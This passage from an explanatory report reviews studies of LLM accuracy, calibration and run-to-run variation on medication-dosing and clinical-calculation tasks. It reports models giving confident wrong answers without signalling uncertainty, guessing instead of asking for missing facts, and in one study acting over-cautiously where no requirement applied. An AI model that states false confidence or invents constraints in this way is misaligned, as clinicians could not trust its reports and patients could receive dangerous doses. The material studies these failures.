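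Using both additions was a better compromise for GPT-5.4-mini. The combination lowered false approvals in seven of the eight models and raised accuracy in seven, but five still recognised fewer ambiguous questions than they did with no additions.

### Confidence in wrong answers

GPT-4o-mini reported a confidence of 9 out of 10 both when it wrongly approved the 2,000 mg doses and when it correctly rejected the 1,500 mg dose, so asking how sure it was would not have helped a user catch the error.

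Other models showed the same weakness. GPT-5.6-terra's stated confidence averaged 9.2 when it was right and 8.6 when it was wrong. Qwen2.5-14B had the widest gap, with averages of 7.9 and 6.6. Kousar and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well confidence matches the success rate. When a well-calibrated model states a confidence of 9, about nine in ten of its answers are correct. The eight models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 23 to 41 percentage points on average.

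The researchers also measured confidence more directly than by asking the model. For the five downloadable models, they recorded the probability that each assigned to its chosen letter when it had to answer A, B or C. Those probabilities averaged between 81% and 95% on wrong answers, only slightly lower than on right ones. Neither measure would give a user a reliable cutoff for seeking a second opinion.

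### How far the answer key can be trusted

DoseBench's answer key follows US package labels, which can be stricter than medical practice. Suppose someone takes 1,000 mg of Extra Strength Tylenol, a US brand of paracetamol, at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m., and asks about another 1,000 mg at 2 a.m. The dose is within the single-dose limit, and the required six hours have passed. But it would bring the 24-hour total to 4,000 mg, and this product's label sets a maximum of 3,000 mg. Under the key, the correct answer would be no until 8 a.m., when the first dose drops out of the 24-hour window. A model that applied the general maximum of 4,000 mg would answer yes at 2 a.m., and many doctors would agree.

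The standard prompt omits the rule that the package label decides the answer, and it omits the annotators' own conventions, such as marking questions mainly about side effects as ambiguous. The two annotators agreed on 222 of the 230 questions, but they shared a written guide, so their agreement shows that the guide was clear, not that pharmacists would have given the same answers. Disputed annotations probably account for some of the errors that disappeared when the models received the drug facts, but they can't account for the approval of 2,000 mg at once.

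The choice of models also limits the findings. Five were small or medium-sized downloadable models from older families, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-terra in 2026, but the researchers ran both with reasoning turned off. Step-by-step reasoning might well have helped the models check several limits in turn, so the results are weak evidence of how the best systems now available would perform.

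### Missing facts and unasked questions

In DoseBench the models could only label a question as ambiguous, but a clinician with an incomplete record can get the missing value. If a question about the woman on dabigatran left out her creatinine, a useful reply would be to ask for it.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested whether models request the information they need. A blood cancer specialist invented 20 difficult cases, and 32 LLMs worked through each in three rounds, from the first clinic visit to the final treatment plan. Each round began with a short description of the patient. The model could then request items one at a time, such as a blood count, a biopsy or a genetic test, and could stop at any point to give a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Five copies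 of an AI judge graded the answers, and their grades agreed well with the specialist's.

The models' overall scores averaged 56.3%, ranging from 40.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. About 17% of requests were invalid, and another 15% were for results not yet available at that stage.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
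| Share of available information obtained | 56.8% | 56.7% | 25.7% |
| Average score | 58.0% | 55.1% | 51.2% |

By the third round, when the genetic results that determine treatment could be requested, the models obtained only a quarter of the available information. Models that obtained more also scored higher (correlation 0.69), but this doesn't prove that extra requests would raise a weak model's score, because a more capable model may both make better requests and interpret the results better. In AnesTRACE, too, retrieving more facts did not guarantee fewer serious errors.

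The falling scores also exaggerate the decline, because the third round required a more precise diagnosis, including the genetic subtype. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%. Braitsch and colleagues stress that early mistakes were hard to undo, since 66% of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete in the first round were still wrong or incomplete in the third. But just over half of the diagnoses that were correct at first also became wrong or incomplete, mostly because the model named the right disease without the newly required detail.

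An AI grader found an identifiable reasoning error in only 8.8% of the written reasoning it examined, and 91% of that reasoning met a standard for high quality. The models' scores were modest by contrast, which may be largely because the grader didn't count incomplete investigation as an error. A clinician who reads only the explanation can therefore find it sound without learning that the model never requested the decisive test.

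These were rare and complicated cancers, and the judge penalised imprecise wording, so the error rates don't apply to questions about a routine hold time. The study is evidence that models stop asking too early, but weaker evidence of how often they would do so in an anaesthetic clinic.

### Why a model ignores what it knows

One explanation for the 2,000 mg error is that a prominent number leads the model to apply one rule and overlook the others. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside medicine. Its title refers to a question about getting to a car wash 50 metres away, for which many chatbots recommended walking, overlooking that the car had to be there. On 1,145 questions of this kind, even the best of 12 models avoided the error only 54.8% of the time, and models did worse when a question contained more irrelevant numbers. Models that failed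 a question could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the distracting task. The researchers selected questions that had tripped up a model, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how distance and the need for the car combine in models' choices between walking and driving. In seven models, the preference for driving grew with distance in much the same way whether the user wanted a car wash or a coffee. Needing the car shifted every answer towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but this usually wasn't enough at short distances. The models were treating an absolute requirement as one consideration to weigh against others. If they treat dosing limits in the same way, they could accept an unacceptable single dose because the daily total looks acceptable.

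Li and colleagues also show that a model can seem to understand a requirement when it is only being cautious. They wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small change of wording removed the hidden requirement from one of the two. Claude Opus 4.6 always made the right choice when the requirement applied, but it also acted as though the requirement applied in 18% of the cases where it didn't. GPT-5.4-mini's checklist results look like a more extreme version of the same pattern.

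Another explanation is that training rewards answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who optimise for such scores end up with models that guess. In line with this, *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason made them more accurate but less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

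Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training more directly in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Their models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, but continued and often answered anyway. The researchers retrained several small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond that point. The retrained models were on average 14.7% better at declining unanswerable questions and could still answer the others. About 60% of the retraining questions were unanswerable, so the models may also have become more cautious in general.

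In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from medical exam questions and, separately, added an option to decline to answer. For most models, adding the option increased uncertainty far more than removing the details did, so whether a model declines may depend more on the question's format than on missing information.

A reward for answering fits the failures involving missing information well but doesn't explain false approvals, because "no" is also an answer. Attention to a single prominent rule explains the 2,000 mg case better, though Kousar and colleagues don't report how many false approvals followed that pattern. A paired test could measure how common it is by asking each model about a single 2,000 mg dose, first without the daily total and then with it.

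## Different answers to the same question

Kousar and colleagues asked each model every painkiller question five times, and the answers didn't always match. Even when the patient's details stay the same, an LLM's answer can vary in four ways.

| Variation | What differs | Example for the 80-year-old on dabigatran |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Nothing the user can see | Her anaesthetist asks twice and reads "120 hours", then "72 hours" |
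| Between users | The person, account or device | A colleague types the identical question and gets another time |
| Between wordings | The phrasing, but not the facts | "When should she stop dabigatran?" and "How long before the epidural is her last capsule?" get different times |
| Between model versions | The model behind the product | The chatbot answers "72 hours" in March and "120 hours" in May |

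Researchers measure variation by comparing a system's answers with each other, and measure accuracy separately, by comparing the answers with an answer key. If a chatbot tells the woman's team "72 hours" three times, its answers are perfectly consistent but all wrong. Answers of "120 hours", "72 hours" and "120 hours" would be less consistent but more accurate, because 120 hours is correct.

The first two kinds are easy to confuse because each user's question is also a separate run. If two colleagues ask once each and get different times, they can't tell whether their accounts caused the difference or whether either of them would have seen both answers by asking again. Separating the two kinds takes many questions or several runs per user. In Willson and colleagues' test of hold times, Gemini's answers differed between users by more than chance would normally produce, so something about the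 users' accounts, devices or locations probably contributed.

### Sampling, hidden context and silent updates

Variation between runs comes mainly from sampling, the weighted random draw that picks each piece of text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives option i a probability of p, its probability at temperature T is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

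Suppose a model gives "120 hours" a probability of 80% and "72 hours" the other 20%. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares both, which gives 0.64 and 0.04, so the probability of "120 hours" rises to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. At zero, the software always picks the most probable option. A lower temperature makes the answers more alike but not more correct. If the model had given the wrong time a probability of 60%, a temperature of zero would raise its error rate from 60% to 100%.

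When users get different answers to the same question, the cause is often hidden context. A chatbot's website usually combines the question with text that the user doesn't see, such as the company's instructions, the user's saved preferences, notes from earlier conversations and web search results, so two people who type the same words can send the model different text.

Companies also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. When Hambrick and colleagues tested six chatbots in 2025, the companies behind Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence didn't disclose which model version each was using, so a clinician who used them in July and again in September couldn't tell whether the model had changed.

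A chatbot's accuracy can depend heavily on its version. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 22 OpenAI models 45 real descriptions of symptoms, ten times each, between January 2025 and January 2026. The models had to choose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and self-care. Their accuracy ranged from 44% to 74%, with no steady improvement over time. The most accurate was o1-mini, from 2024, while the much newer GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers. The study tested triage rather than calculation, but it suggests that an update may not preserve or improve a chatbot's performance on a particular task.

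### Why zero randomness doesn't guarantee identical answers

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the probabilities can still shift slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a compact number format that LLMs commonly use. The next number this format can store after 1 is about 1.008.

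$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043 \rightarrow 1.008$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

In the first line the two small numbers add up to enough to round upwards. In the second, each one disappears separately.

A company's servers process many users' requests together in batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The same question can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

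Such tiny differences matter when two options are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The software chose the most probable word each time, so the two replies differed from that word on.

*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. The replies first differed at about the 103rd token. All 1,000 replies were identical when the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. A model's replies can therefore be fully repeatable, but the company that runs the model has to provide this.

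Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on accuracy by running four small models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. The standard deviation was only one point on a set of 500 problems, so the small size of the first test explains much of the larger figure. A more precise number format removed nearly all the variation.

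Models that write out long reasoning varied more than the others, probably because changing an early word can redirect everything after it. A page of explanation before a hold time allows many more near-ties between words than the hold time alone. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found differences in the final answers as well as in the phrasing.

### Six chatbots and three antibiotic cases

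Hambrick and colleagues' study of antibiotic doses measured both accuracy and variation. They wrote three cases of kidney failure:

- a 25-year-old woman of 60 kg who had stopped producing urine and needed the antibiotic cefepime
- an 11-year-old boy of 35 kg on continuous kidney replacement who also needed cefepime
- the two-year-old on meropenem, whose case also involved a faulty conversion of units.

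Each prompt included the bacterium and the drug level to maintain. The questions are difficult because a dialysis machine and any remaining kidney function both clear the drug, and experts often recommend a range of doses.

Six investigators entered the same text into six chatbots between 22 July and 30 September 2025. They used the free versions, except for two investigators who had Copilot through their institutions. The team had already agreed on reference answers from the research literature. An answer matched fully if it gave the same dose, interval and infusion time, and partially if only the daily total was the same. To measure variation between runs, each investigator also entered the cases into one chatbot three times, each in a new browser session.

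| Chatbot | Agreement with the literature | Agreement with Lexicomp | Matching pairs among three runs (maximum 3) | Average variation in daily dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 72.3% | 2.25 | 50% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 69.3% | 1.5 | 126% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 27.7% | 0.25 | 108% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 63.7% | 1.5 | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 41.7% | 0.5 | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 248% |

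Average agreement with the literature was 63%. Claude's agreement falls by more than half when the answer key is Lexicomp, a drug reference that many hospitals use, instead of the team's reading of the literature. The last two columns don't depend on an answer key.

The variation in daily dose compares the highest of the repeated doses with the lowest:

$$\text{variation} = \frac{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}{\text{lowest}} \times 100\%$$

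If a chatbot recommends 200 mg a day in one run and 2,000 mg in another, the variation is 1,800/200, or 900%. The largest variation in the study was 1,000%, so one answer was 11 times another. ChatGPT averaged 469%, so its highest dose was typically almost six times its lowest. But each average covers only a few prompts, so one extreme case could account for most of it.

The two measures of variation can also conflict. Claude rarely gave the same recommendation twice, yet its daily doses varied less than those of most of the others. This is partly because it sometimes declined to name a dose, and the calculation of dose variation excludes those runs.

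The tone and equations in an answer would not have helped a clinician detect the problem. ChatGPT, whose doses varied most, never acknowledged uncertainty in its 18 answers, while Claude did so in all 18. ChatGPT used equations for how the body handles a drug in 15 answers. The investigators judged all of these equations appropriate, but only half of ChatGPT's doses agreed with the literature. OpenEvidence used no such equations and had the best agreement, perhaps because it always cited relevant published sources and the answer key came from the same literature.

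Some of the errors were dangerous. Copilot twice recommended 4,000 to 6,000 mg of cefepime a day for a patient who produced no urine, and too much cefepime can damage the nervous system.

Claude's tenfold unit slip also left two incompatible doses in its answer about the two-year-old, who weighed 10 kg. A nurse who set the pump by the stated 13 to 17 mg/kg per hour would deliver

$$13 \times 10 \times 24 = 3{,}120 \quad\text{to}\quad 17 \times 10 \times 24 = 4{,}080 \text{ mg a day}$$

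instead of the 320 to 400 mg recommended in the same answer. The team's reference dose was 800 to 1,200 mg, so the daily figure was far too low and the hourly figure far too high.

The doses also varied widely among the six investigators. Three cases are too few to show how much of this came from their accounts, ordinary variation between runs, or updates during the ten weeks. Hambrick and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the companies have since released newer models. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to OpenEvidence's lead in repeatability, since OpenEvidence was the only one of the six systems tested there that never changed its recommendation.

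### Four wordings of one opioid question

When doctors switch a patient from one opioid painkiller to another, they must work out what dose of the new drug will have the same effect. Marton, Corpman and colleagues tested 13 LLMs on this task in *Prompt-engineering improves clinical safety of large language models for opioid equipotency conversion*, a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They worded each invented case in four ways without changing the clinical situation, and sent each question separately so that no earlier conversation could affect the reply.

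The wording accounted for 76% of the variation in answers to the same case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two wordings each produce answers of 26 and 36 mg, while the other two each produce 44 and 54 mg. The overall average is 40 mg, and the average squared distance from it is 106. If every answer had equalled the average for its wording, 31 or 49 mg, that figure would be 81. The wording's share is therefore

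$$\frac{81}{106} \approx 76\%$$

and the rest is variation between runs. A clinician who repeated one wording would see answers 10 mg apart and never learn that another phrasing would move them by 18 mg. The percentage is only a share, however, and would be the same if all the answers lay within a milligram of each other.

Marton and colleagues also tested pairs of opioids at random doses, equivalent to between 5 and 120 mg of morphine a day. They counted an answer as tightly accurate if it was between 0.85 and 1.15 times the expected dose, and as broadly accurate if it was between 0.6 and 1.7 times. Few answers met the tight standard when the models had no reference material. Yet for a given pair of drugs, each model kept using a similar wrong conversion ratio.

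Random doses help locate that kind of error. Imagine that 3 mg of one drug equals 1 mg of another, but a model uses a ratio of 2 to 1. It converts 60 mg to 30 mg instead of 20, and 90 mg to 45 mg instead of 30. The result is always 1.5 times too high, so the error is in the ratio, not the arithmetic. Repeating the same question wouldn't expose it. It would also pass under the broad standard, which seems lenient for drugs that can stop a patient's breathing.

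When the researchers added reference tables and explanations of the units to the prompt, more than half of the models converted a high proportion of doses to morphine equivalents within a narrow margin of error. This suggests that wrong conversion ratios had caused many of the errors, and that those models could use the correct ratios when given them.

### Consistent but wrong

On DoseBench, the set of painkiller questions, consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points in all eight models. Kousar and colleagues defined consistency as the share of the five runs that gave the most common answer, averaged over all questions. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model, at 93.6%, but only 54.8% of its final answers were correct. In the Qwen2.5 family, consistency rose with model size, from 82.9% to 86.0% and 90.6%, but the largest model was less than five percentage points more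 accurate than the smallest.

*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* reports a similar mismatch in cancer treatment. The researchers asked each model four times about each of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, Gemini 3 Pro's later recommendations differed from its first in 12.8% of cases, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o matched the hospital team's decision in 78 cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 72. That difference could be due to chance, so the more consistent model was not clearly better.

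### Taking the majority answer

One remedy for variation is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is independently correct with probability p. The majority of five runs is correct if at least three are, which has a probability of

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For p = 0.7 this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. For p = 0.4 it comes to 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010, or about 32%. Voting reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, so if the model is usually wrong on a question, voting makes it wrong more often.

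The formula applies to a single question, not to a model's average score. A model with 70% accuracy might get the same 70 of 100 questions right every time and the other 30 wrong every time, and voting would leave it at 70%. Real models seem closer to this case than to one where voting raises accuracy to the formula's 84%. When Kopka and colleagues took the majority of ten runs, accuracy changed between −5 and +4 points depending on the model, and fell 0.2 points on average. GPT-5.6-terra scored its 54.8% on DoseBench with a five-run vote.

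Kopka and colleagues had more success with a different rule, which was to take the least urgent of the ten recommendations. This raised accuracy by an average of four points, because most of the models' errors exaggerated the urgency. However, only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the test could hardly show the harm of missing one. For hold times, the equivalent rule for avoiding dangerous errors would be to take the longest time offered. It would prevent some needles from being inserted too early, but would cause more over-cautious errors.

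### What repeating a question can reveal

If a calculation has one right answer, two different answers mean that at least one is wrong. Repeating the question can therefore expose an error that varies between runs, but not one that recurs every time. The table assumes three independent runs and two possible answers.

| Chance of error in each run | All three runs wrong | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
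| 20% | 0.8% | 48% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 27% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Repeating a question works worst as a check on the questions the model most often gets wrong. In Kopka and colleagues' test, GPT-4.5-preview was either right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten on every case, so repetition would not have revealed its errors. Rewording the question may expose errors that identical repeats miss, as the opioid study suggests, but a model that has learned an outdated hold time may give it however the question is worded.

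Disagreement is also harder to interpret when a question calls for judgement. Landon and colleagues deliberately chose four decisions on which doctors themselves differ, and asked six LLMs about each in five new sessions in March and April 2025. One question was whether a 67-year-old woman who had to stop apixaban before a procedure on her arteries should be given another blood thinner to cover the gap. Four models answered no every time, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each gave one answer three times and the opposite answer twice. This inconsistency doesn't prove that either answer was wrong, but a doctor who had asked only once would have seen a firm recommendation and no sign that the model might give the opposite one next time.

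## Testing accuracy before clinical use

A hospital needs a planned test to find out how often a chatbot gives a wrong hold time before a neuraxial block. Trying a few questions isn't enough, because the answers vary and the cases that staff think of first may be the easy ones.

| Requirement | In a test of hold times |
|---|---|
| Correct answer key | Two experts work out each time from a named edition of the guideline without seeing the system's answers, and a third settles disagreements |
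| Realistic cases | Real preoperative notes, including some with no creatinine result |
| Justified tolerance | The testers decide beforehand how many hours' error they will accept in each direction |
| Direction and severity | They record the hours too short or too long, and how much of the drug would remain |
| Repeated runs | They enter each case several times, in new sessions |
| Fixed version | They record the model version, settings and prompt, and test again after any change |

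*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 519 LLM evaluations in medicine, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. It also describes a randomised study in which three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of complete written scenarios, but in fewer than 34.5% of cases when members of the public described the problem themselves. Testing with complete written scenarios can therefore miss a large drop in accuracy.

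Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, came closer to practice by testing six LLMs on the hospital letters and reports of 255 heart patients in Berlin. Two cardiologists independently extracted the facts for the answer key, and a third resolved their disagreements. Even so, the researchers corrected scanning errors by hand before giving the text to the models. The cardiologists also assumed that missing laboratory values were normal, so a model would have received no credit for pointing out a missing value.

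### When 5% is too much and when it means nothing

The 5% margin that *MedCalc-Bench* allows for equations can be too generous for a drug such as phenytoin, which treats epilepsy. Doctors aim for a blood level of 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre, according to *Pharmacokinetic profile of phenytoin in dried blood spot with high-performance liquid chromatography*, and a small increase in dose can push the level into the toxic range. The liver can break down only so much phenytoin a day. As the dose D approaches that maximum, V, the steady blood level C rises steeply:

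$$C = \frac{K \times D}{V - D}$$

K is the blood level at which the liver clears the drug at half its maximum rate, V. For an invented patient with V = 400 mg a day and K = 4 micrograms per millilitre, a daily dose of 320 mg gives a level of 4 × 320/80 = 16 micrograms per millilitre, which is in the target range. A dose 5% higher, 336 mg, gives 4 × 336/64 = 21, which is 31% higher and over the limit. A dose 5% too low gives 12.7, which is still in range, so a sensible tolerance for this patient would be stricter above the correct dose than below it.

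A percentage tolerance may make no difference when testing a risk score. CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat, runs from 0 to 9 in whole points. A five per cent tolerance is less than half a point even at the maximum score, so every wrong total fails, whether or not the mistake matters. Roeschl and colleagues instead checked whether each answer fell on the right side of a threshold used in treatment decisions, which for this score lies between 1 and 2. By that standard, an answer of 1 is an error when the correct score is 2, but an answer of 5 is acceptable when the correct score is 6. They also measured the numerical error, because the threshold check alone would accept an answer of 9 when the correct score is 2.

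### Faults in the answer key

The March 2026 audit *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* checked the programs that calculate the benchmark's answers. Its author, Artus Krohn-Grimberghe, compared all 55 calculators with original publications, guidelines and MDCalc, and wrote tests for each. He used LLMs to help review the code and reports over 20 faults.

| Kind of fault | Number listed | Example |
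|---|---|---|
| Formula or logic | 9 | A conversion for an insulin measure multiplied where it should have divided |
| Programming bug | 5 | Misspelt names made the program ignore part of a score |
| Threshold | 3 | A pneumonia score gave a point for blood urea nitrogen above 19 instead of above 20 |
| Rounding or precision | 3 | A steroid conversion rounded its result partway through |

One of the nine formula changes replaces a liver score with its newer version, which is a choice about which version to follow rather than the correction of a plain mistake. Some of the faults changed many answers in the test, and some changed none.

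One such fault affected the calculation of the Charlson index, which adds up points for long-term illnesses. The program looked for a misspelled entry, "liver_diease", and so gave every patient with liver disease zero points for it. The standard index gives three points for moderate or severe liver disease. If such a patient has four points from other illnesses, the correct total is 7, but the answer key has 4, the total a model would reach by overlooking the liver disease. A model that reads the note properly is therefore marked wrong.

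The other example is APACHE II, a score for how ill an intensive care patient is. Two parts of the program used different names for severe chronic illness, so the program never added the points for it to the total. This caused ten of the answers that the audit's strongest model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, appeared to get wrong. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for LLMs, reports that the current benchmark has 20 questions per calculator, so the mismatch spoiled half of the APACHE II questions. The audit says that it used corrected calculators for scoring "where applicable", but evidently not for these ten answers.

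### Giving the model the formula

Krohn-Grimberghe then tried open-book prompting, which supplies the formula or scoring rule with the question, on two mid-range models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A third version of the prompt also specified which hospital visit to use and what steps to follow.

| Model | Questions | No formula | With formula | With formula and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
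| GLM-4.6V | 1,100 | 51.9% | 81.5% | 82.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 275 | 36.0% | 85.5% | 84.0% |

The audit's abstract reports a rise from about 52% to 81–85%, but only GLM-4.6V started at 52%. The newer GLM-4.7 started lower, perhaps because GLM-4.6V had used a computer program for some of the arithmetic without reporting it. Both gains are large, and the extra instructions made hardly any difference.

GPT-5.2-Thinking's estimated accuracy is 95% to 97%, depending on how the 58 questions that it and GLM-4.6V both got wrong are counted. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 29 of these errors to the model and 19 to faults in the answer key or the scoring, and called ten ambiguous. He based these judgements partly on GPT-5.2-Thinking's assessment of its own answers, so the 95% figure, which counts all 58 as wrong, is safer.

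He concludes that the benchmark mostly tests whether a model remembers formulas and can do arithmetic. The results support him on memory, but the formulas he supplied came from the benchmark's own programs, so a model could gain marks by copying a faulty rule that also produced the answer key. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning the benchmark's conventions.

The argument that testing a model's memory of formulas has little clinical value is convincing, because doctors look formulas up. But a model that scores 95% when given the formula may still not be ready for patients. The benchmark's questions name the calculator, so they don't test whether the model can choose one or recognise when the calculation is inappropriate. In one note, a man of 51 had a creatinine of 1.0 at a clinic on 28 July and 2.0 in an emergency department on 3 August. GLM-4.7 used the first value,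 while the benchmark's answer used the second, which gives a creatinine clearance of 30.3 mL/min. The Cockcroft-Gault equation assumes a stable creatinine level, but a level that doubles in six days means the kidneys are deteriorating quickly. A good clinician would therefore distrust an estimate based on either value, but the benchmark gives no credit for recognising this.

### Physicians check the labels

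Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, examined the original 1,047 test questions of a clinical benchmark. GPT-4 had extracted the patient data for the answer key, so its misreadings were carried into the reference answers. In one case it seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, and recorded an albumin level that no living patient could have. Another question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

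Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search and a calculator, worked out each answer without seeing the original. The researchers accepted a new answer when at least four copies agreed, or when three agreed and another came close. This produced 887 new answers. For 286 questions, or 27% of the full test set, the new answer either differed from the original by more than 5% or was that the question could not be answered.

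Three physicians then reviewed 50 of the most contentious cases, with one physician per case. The original answer matched the physician's in 10 cases (20%) and the new answer in 37 (74%). The new labels are clearly better, but the claim that "at least 27%" of the original labels are wrong is too firm. If the original labels were right in a fifth of all 286 disputed cases, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set, but there may be further errors in the 160 questions where the Gemini copies' answers didn't agree.

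Some disputes had no single right answer. To get the morphine equivalent of a methadone dose above 60 mg a day, older American guidance used a conversion factor of 12, and the current guidance uses 4.7. A daily dose of 100 mg therefore converts to 1,200 mg under the older guidance and 470 mg under the current guidance, so an answer key has to specify which edition it uses.

Wrong labels also distort the scores of good models. In February 2026, four leading LLMs scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones. Part of that rise may not reflect greater accuracy, because another LLM produced most of the revised labels, and different models can make the same mistakes.

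The benchmark's developers have been revising it since November 2025, so a model's measured accuracy depends on the version of the answer key as well as the version of the model. Ye and colleagues audited the first release and Krohn-Grimberghe audited a later one called Verified, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

### What 50 answers can show

Even with a perfect answer key, a small test gives only a rough error rate. ChatGPT 5.3 made 10 dangerous errors in the 50 answers about waiting times that Willson and colleagues counted. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with such a result. One standard method, for an observed rate p in n answers, is

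$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

ChatGPT made 10 dangerous errors in 50 questions, so its true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from 11% to 33%, based on the confidence interval. Gemini 3.1 made 6 in 50, which gives an interval of about 6% to 24%.

A perfect score needs the same caution. If a system gives a dangerous answer in 1% of cases, the chance that it gives none in 300 independent cases is

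$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

or about one in twenty. A test with no errors in 300 cases therefore still allows a true rate near 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n cases without an error is 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. For a hospital that places thousands of epidurals a year, the difference between those two limits is considerable.

The calculation requires different cases. Suppose a team writes 30 vignettes, runs each ten times and sees no errors. It has 300 answers, but if the model gives the same answer every time, the other nine runs of each vignette add nothing about how it handles other patients. The upper limit is then the one for 30 cases, almost 10%. Real models fall somewhere in between. If m is the number of runs per vignette and r measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, the number of independent cases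 that N answers are worth is roughly

$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With r = 0.8, the 300 answers are worth about 37 cases.

Willson and colleagues' 50 answers have a milder form of this problem because they came from two questions about each of 25 patients. If ChatGPT always got both questions about a patient right or both wrong, the evidence would amount to 5 errors in 25 cases, and its confidence interval would widen to between 9% and 39%. Repeated runs are still useful because they show how often a user would get a bad answer for a given patient, but the confidence interval should count each vignette as one observation. No confidence interval corrects for vignettes that are easier or harder than a clinic's real patients.

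### At another hospital

A system that passes accuracy tests at one hospital may fail them at another. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* explains that a statistical model can learn local treatment habits as if they were facts about the body. LLMs depend less on one hospital's records, but units and abbreviations still vary between hospitals. The dabigatran patient's creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL would appear in many European records as 124 micromoles per litre.

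*Mechanism-informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment* describes an external test of two machine learning models. Tacrolimus prevents the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and doctors adjust the dose to keep its blood level within narrow limits. The researchers trained the models on kidney patients in Michigan, then applied them without retraining to 164 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The MIMIC-IV patients had lower tacrolimus levels, averaging 6.7 nanograms per millilitre compared with 9.7 in Michigan, possibly because the hospitals followed different protocols.

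In the new group, the models' predictions were off by 1.7 nanograms on average, compared with 2.2 for a conventional pharmacological model. The models were still more accurate, but an error of 1.7 is a quarter of the group's typical level, which is a lot for a drug with a narrow therapeutic range. External validation of this kind is uncommon. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* reviewed 115 studies and found that only ten reported it. TRIPOD+AI is the reporting guideline for clinical prediction models built with regression or machine learning.

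### Running silently beside usual care

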